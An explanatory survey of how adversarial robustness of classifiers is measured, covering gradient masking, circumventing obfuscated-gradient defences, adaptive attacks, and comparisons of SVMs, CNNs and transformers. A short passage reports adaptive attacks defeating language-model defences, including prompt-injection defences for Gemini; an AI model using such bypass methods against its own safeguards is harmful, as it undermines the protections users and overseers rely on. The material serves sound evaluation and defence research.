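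*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found vanishing gradients in undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. ResNet-20, a convolutional network with about 568,000 parameters, produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6 for one marked bubble. The computer rounded the resulting probabilities to 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero. When the network was trained only on easy examples, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

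The masking reversed a comparison between a small and a large model. After training on a harder set that included faint and partial marks, ResNet-20 kept 64.7 percent of its initially correct answers under APGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 16/255, while a linear SVM with 2,001 parameters kept 50 percent. When the attack used a difference of logits as its loss instead, the SVM still kept 50 percent, but ResNet-20 kept none.

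*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways defences hide gradients and a remedy for each.

Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is zero. An attack can get around this by running the real model forwards but replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80 percent at a budget of about 8/255. BPDA reduced it to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training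 achieved without the encoding.

Other defences add randomness, for instance by rescaling and padding each image differently each time. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws. Averaging brought the rescaling defence's accuracy to zero, although its designers had measured 32.8 percent under their strongest attack and had called an attack on many more draws computationally impossible.

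The remaining group of defences runs a long computation before classifying, such as repeatedly adjusting the image with a generative model to remove any perturbation. Gradients vanish or explode when passed back through so many stages. For one such defence, PixelDefend, using BPDA again to skip the difficult stages reduced accuracy from a reported 46 percent to 9 percent.

### How adaptive evaluation became the standard

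These attacks came from a survey of nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, one of which was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

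They also listed five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate;
- an unlimited budget still leaves some inputs correctly classified.

The ballot classifiers showed the last two clearly. Under APGD with cross-entropy, ResNet-20's robust accuracy rose from 16.8 to 64.7 percent as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

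A warning sign can come from the attack's settings rather than the model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM against cybersecurity classifiers and attributes this to PGD's step size. The conventional step of 0.01 was the weakest of five settings, and PGD was stronger than FGSM at steps of 0.05 or more.

Researchers responded to the broken defences with adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the finished defence and designs an attack for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet they examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks.

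In the original tests, researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what the new defence required. Some attacks maximised a loss that could reach its highest value without the label changing, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have broken all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their results show that a paper can include an adaptive attack and still greatly overestimate robustness, but not how often published defences fail, because they picked the defences to illustrate different ideas.

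*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from top venues that later adaptive attacks bypassed. Attacks that aren't tailored to a particular defence can also expose inflated results. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the testing literature, notes that AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one of more than 50 models, often by over 10 percentage points. A standard package makes results comparable, but someone can design a defence that happens to defeat every attack in it, so it works best as a minimum test, with an adaptive attack in addition.

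### What current practice requires

Since 2025, research has shifted from the defences to the attacks themselves. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, which ran 102 attacks on nine networks with a fixed limit on forward and backward passes. For each network, they plot robust accuracy against perturbation budget and form a curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. An attack scores 100 percent for optimality if its curve matches this one.

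The same attack can score very differently depending on its implementation. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 percent in one software library and 26 percent in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher who used the weaker version would measure a much higher robust accuracy for the same model, and might name the same attack in the paper either way.

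Doldo and colleagues examined how long PGD needs to run. On each of 12 defended networks, PGD took a median of only two or three steps on the images where it succeeded. Some images can take thousands of steps, though, and nobody knows in advance which ones. On images where it failed, PGD often ended up cycling through the same few points at the edge of the permitted region. Because the step size is fixed, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps forever. Stopping at the first repeat therefore gives exactly the same result, and on one large ImageNet model it cut the number of steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million.

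A flat curve of accuracy against attack steps doesn't prove that the attack has reached the highest possible loss, because it may be cycling. Croce and Hein found that PGD with momentum tended to level off below the highest reachable loss, whatever its step size. Restarting from new points or switching to a different attack helps show whether the search is stuck or finished.

No attack is best on every network. Croce and Hein found APGD stronger than ordinary PGD on average, but Doldo and colleagues found several newer networks on which plain PGD was much stronger. On CIFAR-10, APGD with cross-entropy left 70.1 percent accuracy for a large transformer, XCiT-L12, and 58.4 percent for an 18-layer convolutional network. PGD with a fixed step size left 59.1 and 59.6 percent, so the larger network's lead of almost 12 points disappeared. The two networks were also trained differently, so neither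 result isolates the effect of size.

Checking diagnostics is faster than running every attack and can reveal a bad test, but it doesn't measure robustness. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that a gradient attack has malfunctioned. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD against a small convolutional network trained in different ways on pictures of clothing. The loss curves and the steadiness of the gradient directions looked similar for adversarially trained versions whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished these versions better.

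A careful evaluation now must at least assume an attacker who knows the whole defence and adapts to it. It must also run several attacks with different losses, including one that doesn't use the model's own gradients, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. For example, a compression defence in *Keep It Real* (2025) resisted attacks through its own gradients but failed when the attacker used gradients from a stand-in model. Evaluators must also check the attack code, tune the step size and run the attack until more effort stops helping.

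Athalye and colleagues think it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations. They argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the same standard to language models, giving the attacker ample computation to find out whether a defence works at all. Their adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Google's developers came to a similar view in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and test each defence with attacks optimised against it.

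Even a careful evaluation gives a looser bound on worst-case robustness for text than for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that white-box optimisation reliably found the worst cases for image classifiers, whereas on text it is close to random search and human experts often do better. A low success rate for a gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

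### Comparing a small model with a large one

Any of these errors can affect the measurement of a single model. They are a greater risk when comparing models of different sizes, because an error may grow or shrink with model size and be mistaken for an effect of size on robustness.

Clean accuracy usually changes with model size, and robust accuracy and attack success rate can then rank models differently, as with models A and B. A larger model may classify extra images correctly, probably difficult ones near the decision boundary, but misclassify them under attack. This raises its attack success rate without changing its robust accuracy. Comparing the models only on images that both classify correctly removes this effect, but the paper should also report results for the full set. Cinà and colleagues warn that unequal clean accuracy also distorts the area under a robustness curve, since the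 curve starts higher for a model with higher clean accuracy.

A badly chosen perturbation budget can hide differences between models. Among the ballot classifiers trained on easy examples, four kept 100 percent accuracy at 8/255: the SVM, a small convolutional network, ResNet-20 and a transformer with 57 million parameters. At 255/255, all four fell to zero under the logit-based loss. At 64/255, they ranged from 13.8 to 58.4 percent. Of these budgets, only 64/255 separates the models, and a person can easily see a perturbation of that size. At the usual budgets, almost all undefended photograph classifiers drop to nearly zero accuracy, so they can't be meaningfully ranked.

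Differences in training can outweigh differences in size. ResNet-20 kept 99.5 percent accuracy at 16/255 after training on the easy ballots and none after training on the harder set. VGG-16, a much larger convolutional network, kept 13.7 percent at 8/255 after training on the easy set and 100 percent after training on the harder one. Training settings can affect the measurement as well as the model. *Auto-ART* cites work in which TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, masked gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. Published models of different sizes often also differ in data, training time and settings, so ranking them by parameter count shows little about the effect of size.

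A robustness measurement can also mislead because of the length of the attack. In an invented example, a small and a large model each classify 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the same PGD attack runs on both.

| PGD steps | Small model, robust accuracy | Large model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| 100 | 40.5% | 41.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 37.0% |

A paper that ran the attack for only 10 steps would report that size improves robustness by six points, but after 1,000 steps the large model is three points less robust than the small one. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the attack succeeded on 50 more images against the small model and 450 more against the large one, so it probably hasn't converged on the large model and the gap could widen. The 10-step figures were correct as upper bounds on robustness, but the large model's was at least 11 points too high.

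It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Doldo and colleagues found that most successful attacks need only a few steps, so a large reversal probably requires some gradient masking or two models that are close to begin with. But *TRS* (2021) reports that two defences built from ensembles of networks had much lower robust accuracy under many attack iterations than their designers had measured with few.

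The compute needed for each attack step also matters, because in a dense network it grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. If each step on the large model in the example takes ten times as much compute, 100 steps on it use as much as 1,000 on the small one. At equal attack compute, the large model is still ahead, by 41.5 to 40.0 percent, but it is behind when both models are attacked for 1,000 steps. Equal compute is the fairer basis for measuring how much compute it takes to fool a model. Finding out whether adversarial examples exist requires running the attack to the end on both models.

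Cost also limits how thoroughly anyone tests the largest models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that many outside researchers won't have the resources or the incentive to re-test defences for large language models. If so, large models may seem more robust partly because researchers have tested them with weaker attacks.

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, designed a size comparison with several of these problems in mind. They trained three kinds of network at ten widths each, keeping the depth and training procedure the same within each kind. They attacked every network with PGD and AutoAttack over a range of budgets, and none of the six failure indicators flagged a problem. To save computation, they used only 1,000 test images, so accuracies near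 50 percent have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. They also summarise each model by the area under its error curve, which mixes clean accuracy with robustness. Using the same weight decay at every width also doesn't guarantee the same degree of smoothing.

### Checks for a size comparison

A claim that size makes a model easier or harder to fool deserves more trust the more of these conditions it meets:

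1. The models have the same training data, training procedure and input resolution, or the researchers measure the effect of each difference separately.
2. There are several sizes and more than one training run per size, and the differences exceed both the variation between runs and the margin of error from the test set.
3. The results include clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate for every size.
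4. The budgets include some at which no model is close to 0 or 100 percent, and accuracy falls to zero when the budget is unlimited.
5. The attack runs until extra steps and restarts stop lowering accuracy, and the researchers check this on the largest model as well as the smallest.
6. At least two losses and one attack that doesn't rely on the model's own gradients give the same ranking.
7. If the models have a defence, the attack targets that defence.
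8. The researchers state the attack compute for each size and whether they held steps or compute equal.

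## How do SVMs, neural networks and CNNs compare?

An SVM and a convolutional network may share only the task, whereas a small and a large version of one network can also share training data, training procedure and inputs. A gap in robustness between an SVM and a convolutional network could therefore come from the form of the model, the strength of its regularisation, the number of inputs it takes, or the attack. No kind of classifier has been the safest in every comparison, and several that looked safer than others lost that advantage when researchers changed the attack or the training.

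### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel and small neural networks as detectors of malicious PDFs. They took 500 malicious files from the Contagio collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and averaged their results over five random splits into training and test sets of 500 files each. They represented each file as roughly 100 keyword counts, which the attacker could raise but not lower.

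A test set held about 250 harmless files, so the false alarm rate of 0.5 percent is roughly one file. One or two unusual files could therefore shift a detector's threshold, and small differences between the detectors mean little.

The classifiers differed widely in how easily they were evaded. An attacker using plain gradient descent on the score got almost every malicious file past the linear SVMs by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the strength of regularisation. The RBF SVMs took more additions to evade. A likely reason is that each extra copy of a keyword changes a linear score by the same amount, up to the cap of 100, whereas an RBF score depends on how similar the file is to stored examples. Past some point, more copies of the same keyword make the file less similar to the legitimate examples as well as the malicious ones, so they stop helping the attacker.

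The neural networks, with 5 or 20 hidden neurons, looked much safer than either type of SVM because their output was almost flat around most malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stopped after a few steps, an effect later called gradient masking. When Biggio and colleagues added the density term, which pulls the attack towards regions full of legitimate files, many more malicious files got past the networks. The RBF SVM also became significantly easier to evade. The linear SVM became harder to evade, because plain descent already followed the best direction and the density term diverted the attack from it. Neither attack was stronger against all three kinds of detector, so a fair comparison has to test each detector with the attack that works better against it.

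Biggio and colleagues also used two-dimensional examples to show why the shape of the decision boundary matters. If the boundary encloses the malicious examples, the attacker can change her file in any direction that makes it unlike known malware. If it encloses the legitimate examples, she has to make the file resemble a legitimate one, which may be impossible when the file must still carry a working exploit. They suggest penalising "blind spots", regions that the detector labels legitimate although they contain hardly any training data. This would probably cause more false alarms on unusual but harmless files.

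### Margins and regularisation

An SVM might be expected to resist evasion better than other linear classifiers, since it places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the training problem of a linear SVM as

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C × (total margin violation)

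The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every training example whose score is wrong, or right by less than 1. A larger C makes the model fit the training examples more closely, but allows larger weights.

An example with a score of 1 lies at an L2 distance of 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so small weights give a wide margin. This gives some protection against evasion, but the margin applies only to training examples that satisfy the margin constraint, and a new image may fall much closer to the boundary. An L2 distance that seems large can also be a small change to each pixel. A distance of 1.4 spread evenly over a 784-pixel digit changes each pixel by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

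An RBF SVM maximises its margin in the space its kernel defines, so a margin that is wide there may not be wide in pixels. Its parameter count isn't fixed, because the trained model stores every training example on or inside the margin, along with a weight for each. The number of these examples usually grows with the training set, so the model can gain parameters without any change to its design.

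### Digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested whether regularisation has the same effect across algorithms. Using handwritten 8s and 9s, they trained two versions each of linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression, neural networks and ridge classifiers (linear models fitted by squared error with a penalty on the weights). They called the weakly regularised version high-complexity and the strongly regularised version low-complexity. For the linear SVMs, C was 100 in the high-complexity version and 0.01 in the low-complexity one. They trained each classifier on 5,900 digits, attacked it on 1,000 test digits, and ran the experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

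For every algorithm, the high-complexity version had larger input gradients and made more errors at an L2 budget of 1. Demontis and colleagues counted how often the high-complexity version did worse in ten runs, and reported p-values below 0.01 for all five algorithms. Doing worse in nine of the ten would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the high-complexity version must have done worse in every run.

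The experiment was repeated on Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is a list of yes/no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission or contains a suspicious web address. The models were trained on 30,000 apps, using the 5,000 most informative of roughly a million features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, since removal might break the app. In all ten runs, the high-complexity version of each algorithm was again easier to evade than the low-complexity version.

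Comparisons between algorithms were less clear. Demontis and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones, but part of this apparent advantage could come from the attack failing to find the best perturbation. Against a linear classifier, the attack finds the best perturbation or one very close to it, but against an RBF SVM or a neural network it can stop at a poor local maximum of the loss. They reduced this risk by running the attack from two starting points, the original digit and a point in the direction of a random digit from the other class, but their error rates for nonlinear classifiers are still lower bounds.

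We can't rank different algorithms by vulnerability using the size of their input gradients. The high-complexity logistic classifier had the largest average input gradient but wasn't the most vulnerable. Scores from different algorithms have different scales, so Demontis and colleagues compare gradients only between models that use the same algorithm.

Demontis and colleagues define complexity as the capacity to fit the training data, which a developer can limit by using fewer parameters or by keeping the parameter values small. Their white-box tests used only the second method, so the two versions of each network and linear model had the same number of parameters. The experiments are good evidence that lower effective complexity makes evasion harder, but they didn't test the effect of parameter count.

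### Minimum distortions on digits

The size of the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification can be compared across models because it doesn't depend on the scale of their scores. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured it for linear classifiers and fully connected networks trained on all ten digits. They report the average distortion at which every digit was misclassified, calculated as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale where a change from black to white is 1.

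| Classifier | Penalty on the weights | Clean test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | very light | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | very light | 1.5% | 0.065 |

The lightly regularised linear classifier and the two networks needed almost the same distortion, about 15 to 17 grey levels per pixel, although the networks have roughly 90,000 and 199,000 parameters and the linear classifier has 7,850. Making the penalty on the linear classifier 10,000 times heavier more than doubled the distortion without changing the parameter count. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues, but the added robustness reduced accuracy, and the most robust classifier in the table misclassifies one clean digit in five.

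These distances are approximate. *Persistent Classification* (2024) repeated the measurement and found an average distortion of 0.123 for the lightly regularised linear classifier, about twice the original figure, although clean accuracy was nearly the same. That difference is almost as large as the whole range in the table. A less thorough attack finds larger perturbations, so distortions from separate studies may depend on the attack as much as on the classifier.

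Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable in much the same way as linear classifiers because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many small changes add up. If so, a model built from strongly curved functions should do better. They tested a shallow RBF network, which scores an image by its closeness to a learned template for each class. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4 percent of digits, compared with 89.4 percent for their deep network and 99.9 percent for a linear classifier.

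The RBF network was also much less confident in its errors, averaging 1.2 percent confidence compared with the deep network's 97.6 percent. A system that can refuse to answer could use that low confidence to decide when to do so. But FGSM takes only one step along a straight line, so it is a weak test of a strongly curved function, and an attack with many steps would probably find more errors. The RBF network also had too little capacity to classify clean digits very well, and Goodfellow and colleagues didn't present it as a replacement for deep networks.

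### Proofs for SVMs and nearest neighbours

Attacks leave open whether an RBF SVM is robust or merely hard to search. For a classifier with such a simple formula, it is possible to prove that some perturbations can't succeed. A Lipschitz bound is the quickest way. Let ‖w‖ be the length of the SVM's weight vector in the kernel's space, which anyone can calculate from the stored examples and their weights. For an RBF kernel, a perturbation of L2 length r changes the score by at most

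‖w‖ × √(2γ) × r

If the score is larger than that, the label can't change. An RBF SVM is smoother when γ and ‖w‖ are small, because the bound grows with both. A small γ gives a wide kernel and a slowly changing score, and a small C usually keeps ‖w‖ down. Raising γ from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the bound by ten if ‖w‖ stays the same.

Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella developed a more precise method in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019). It starts from the set of all images within the budget, representing each pixel as a range of values. From these it calculates a range for the distance to each stored example, then for each similarity, and finally for the score. If all scores in the final range have the same sign, no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

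Plain ranges can be very loose, because a calculation may assume that a pixel is at its brightest for one stored example and at its darkest for another. Ranzato and Zanella reduce this looseness with affine forms, which track how several quantities depend on the same pixel. They tested this on SVMs with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. On digits, they proved robustness for a large share of the test images, larger than comparable methods had achieved for neural networks. The SVMs may be more robust, or their shorter formulas may just be easier to bound, since looseness builds up with every layer of a network.

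Nearest-neighbour classifiers and tree ensembles have no useful gradients, so they rarely appear in these comparisons. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example, which makes it easy to prove a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs. If the closest example with the right label is at a distance of 4 and the closest with a wrong label is at 7, the attacker must move the input by at least 1.5, because a move of length r changes each distance by no more than r. Demontis and colleagues attacked random forests of 30 trees with perturbations computed for other models, and on digits this worked at small budgets. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, about half a grey level, so the attack changed the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross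 a threshold like this in every tree. On Android apps, where the attacker could add only a few features, the forests were much more robust, though an attack designed for trees might have done better than these transferred ones.

### The number of inputs

Most robustness figures for SVMs come from digits with 784 inputs, and most figures for CNNs come from photographs with around 150,000. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed why this matters. Developers usually start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so that the outputs stay on a reasonable scale. With d inputs, each entry of the input gradient is then roughly proportional to 1/√d. The L1 norm of the gradient adds up d such entries, so it grows in proportion to

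d × 1/√d = √d

An L-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient, which grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values. √d is 28 for a digit image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, so the same change to each pixel raises the loss about 14 times as much for the photograph. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the growth rate is the same for many standard architectures, including convolutional ones.

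The proof covers networks before training, but in their experiments on enlarged images the dependence remained after both ordinary and robust training, though stronger regularisation weakened it. Demontis and colleagues similarly explain that attacks on deep networks can be invisible because many inputs and light regularisation together produce large gradients, so a tiny perturbation is enough.

More pixels don't have to make a classifier more vulnerable, though. Suppose someone enlarges a digit to 56 by 56 pixels by copying each pixel into a block of four. A linear classifier can divide each of its old weights by four and give one part to each copy. Its score and the L1 norm of its weights stay the same, so an L-infinity attacker needs the same change per pixel as before. But the penalty on squared weights falls from w² to 4 × (w/4)², or w²/4, for each original weight. At the same setting,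 the larger classifier is therefore regularised only a quarter as strongly, which may explain some of the effect of input size.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes that linear classifiers on digits and deep networks on photographs have the same problem. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are large enough for a person to see. They look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the attack partly redraws the digit. Deep networks on photographs are fooled by invisible perturbations with no recognizable pattern. On this view, the argument from linearity is incomplete because it doesn't predict which datasets will have adversarial examples or how large the perturbations must be.

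Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the input requires testing both models on the same images. The ballot experiments did this, and the linear SVM withstood the logit-based attack better than the convolutional network ResNet-20, contrary to the trend that Demontis and colleagues found. The two studies differ in norm, regularisation and task, so they don't establish which kind of model is safer in general, but they do rule out a ranking that holds in every case.

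### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters at every position in an image, using the same weights each time. The widely used ResNet-50 has 64 filters in its first layer, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, for a total of 9,408 weights. Connecting 64 neurons to the whole photograph would take 9.6 million. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then combines information from all the patches through attention, which calculates how much each patch should influence every other. Both kinds of network take the same photographs as input, so input size no longer confuses the comparison.

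Early studies concluded that transformers were more robust than CNNs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, pointed out that these studies had compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with about 86 million, and had trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 training passes each through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two had almost identical clean accuracy, 76.9 and 76.8 percent.

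Without a defence, DeiT-S was slightly more robust than ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1 percent accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8 percent. But 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. At 4/255, a standard budget for ImageNet, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero.

Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training, with one attack step per image and a budget of 4/255. This worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which had only about 4 percent accuracy under a five-step attack. Transformers usually need strong data augmentation, meaning random distortions and mixtures of the training images, and adding the attacks made the images too hard to learn from. When Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data, DeiT-S's accuracy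 rose to about 44 percent. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was then 35.5 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for ResNet-50.

Replacing the ReLU activation function in ResNet-50 with GELU, which DeiT-S used, removed the gap between the two models. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU is a similar function with a smooth bend. Adversarial training computes input gradients to generate its attacks, and the sudden jump in ReLU's slope makes these gradients less useful. With GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.50 percent for DeiT-S. The change raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by nine points without adding parameters.

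Equal training is hard to define for such different networks. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the optimiser that Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S. Training DeiT-S in the usual way for CNNs was stable, but cut its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by 8.4 points, to 31.9 percent. Because identical settings would have favoured one network or the other, the comparison uses a procedure suited to each and matches the number of passes, the training attack and the approximate parameter count.

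Training also explained why DeiT-S appeared more robust than ResNet-50 to texture patch attacks, which paste a few textured patches over at most 10 percent of the image. Against four patches, the undefended DeiT-S kept 47.7 percent accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7 percent. DeiT-S had been trained with augmentations that included CutMix, which resembles the attack because it pastes part of one training image into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix and one other augmentation raised its accuracy to 52.4 percent.

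Recent reviews mostly accept this correction. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that CNNs can match or beat vision transformers against strong gradient attacks when size and training are matched, and that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training. Its evidence is also a comparison of ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, so it adds little independent support. An image can be written as a sum of waves, and an attacker can shift these waves slightly (changing their phase) instead of changing pixels directly. The paper reports that transformers lost accuracy more steeply than ResNet under such shifts. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that such comparisons of transformers and CNNs mostly measure performance and don't analyse what attention contributes during adversarial training.

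Newer results for adversarially trained networks still often put transformers ahead. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with an ImageNet benchmark, the five most robust models under AutoAttack at 4/255 were all transformers. ViT-S/16, a transformer about the size of DeiT-S, kept 39.2 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 34.9 percent for ResNet-50. However, the transformers trained for 300 passes over the data with strong augmentation, while the CNNs trained for 90 with only simple cropping and flipping. The 4.3-point lead is also smaller than the 8.5-point gap between this ResNet-50 and the ReLU ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues trained, even though those two have the same architecture.

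*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found the opposite order for networks pretrained on large datasets with either ordinary or robust training. It adapted 40 of these networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, to six small datasets using standard adversarial training and a variant called TRADES, and tuned the settings for each one separately. CNNs were best on all six datasets, and a version of ConvNeXt, a CNN whose design borrows from transformers, ranked first overall. The ranking combines clean accuracy, accuracy under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and accuracy on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, so a highly ranked network isn't necessarily the hardest to fool with any one attack. CNNs gained more from TRADES than from standard adversarial training, while transformers did about equally well with both.

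The closest recent match between two large networks is in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used ConvNeXt-L, a CNN with 197.8 million parameters, and Swin-L, a transformer with 196.5 million. Both had 300 passes of adversarial training with the same type of optimiser, a three-step attack and a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, ConvNeXt-L was 60.1 percent accurate and Swin-L 62.3 percent. The test used 1,000 images, so the difference is 22 images, and each figure has a margin of error of about three points. This is too little evidence to say the transformer is more robust.

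Two networks with similar robust accuracy can still classify images differently. Reznik and colleagues searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one robust network would assign to one class and another network to a different class, both with high probability. They tried every pairing of four networks, two CNNs and two transformers, and produced 1,008 pictures. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People mostly agreed, and the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 percent of the time. Each network matched people's choices on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the pictures it was tested on. The average had to be 50 percent, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given answer, but no network did noticeably better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues also took into account the strength of each network's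 prediction and people's confidence in their answers, they found a weak positive match with human judgements for the two CNNs. Robust accuracy covers only small changes to natural photographs, and these pictures lay well outside that range.

Robustness can differ more among CNNs than it does between CNNs and transformers in any of the matched comparisons. *EasyRobust* trained all its own CNNs by the same basic procedure. VGG-16, an older design with about 138 million parameters, kept 25.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while EfficientNet-B3, with about 12 million, kept 41.7 percent. Adding a module that reweights the network's internal channels gave ResNet-50 more parameters and raised its clean accuracy from 65.1 to 66.7 percent, but lowered its robust accuracy from 34.9 to 33.6 percent. Parameter count is a poor guide to robustness when the designs differ, so testing the effect of size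 requires comparing networks of the same design.

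## What does theory predict about model size?

Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting the points with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. Their theorem is the main theoretical reason to expect that larger models can be harder to fool. In other theorems, robustness gets worse with size or doesn't change. Most of these results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the model has to fit and how training picks its parameters.

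### The universal law of robustness

Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each with d input values and a label between −1 and 1. Scale the inputs so that each has an L2 norm, or length, of about 1. The labels contain noise with variance σ², so two identical inputs could have different labels. If the model's average squared error on the training data is clearly below σ², then its Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input) is at least of order

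√(nd/p)

The full formula also has a logarithmic factor and a factor of η/σ, where η is how far the error is below σ². The bound holds with high probability for every function the model can represent, so no training method can avoid it as long as the model fits the data that closely.

Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj had conjectured the law for two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke proved it for almost any model with adjustable parameters, including deep networks, as long as their values aren't enormous. A weight that a convolutional network reuses at many positions counts as one parameter.

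A model with n parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d, while one with nd parameters could have a constant of about 1. Halving the lower bound takes four times as many parameters. For well-separated data, a simple construction achieves a constant of about 1 with about nd parameters. It adds up smooth bumps, one centered at each training input, with that input's label as the height. Each bump has d coordinates and one height, so storing them all takes n(d + 1) numbers.

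### Why a small model can't fit noise smoothly

The proof works by counting functions. In the extreme case, every label is a coin flip, +1 or −1. If we fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing any data, the chance that f fits the data depends on how the inputs are spread out.

Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that for any function with Lipschitz constant L, the value at a random input differs from the average value by t or more with probability at most

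2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

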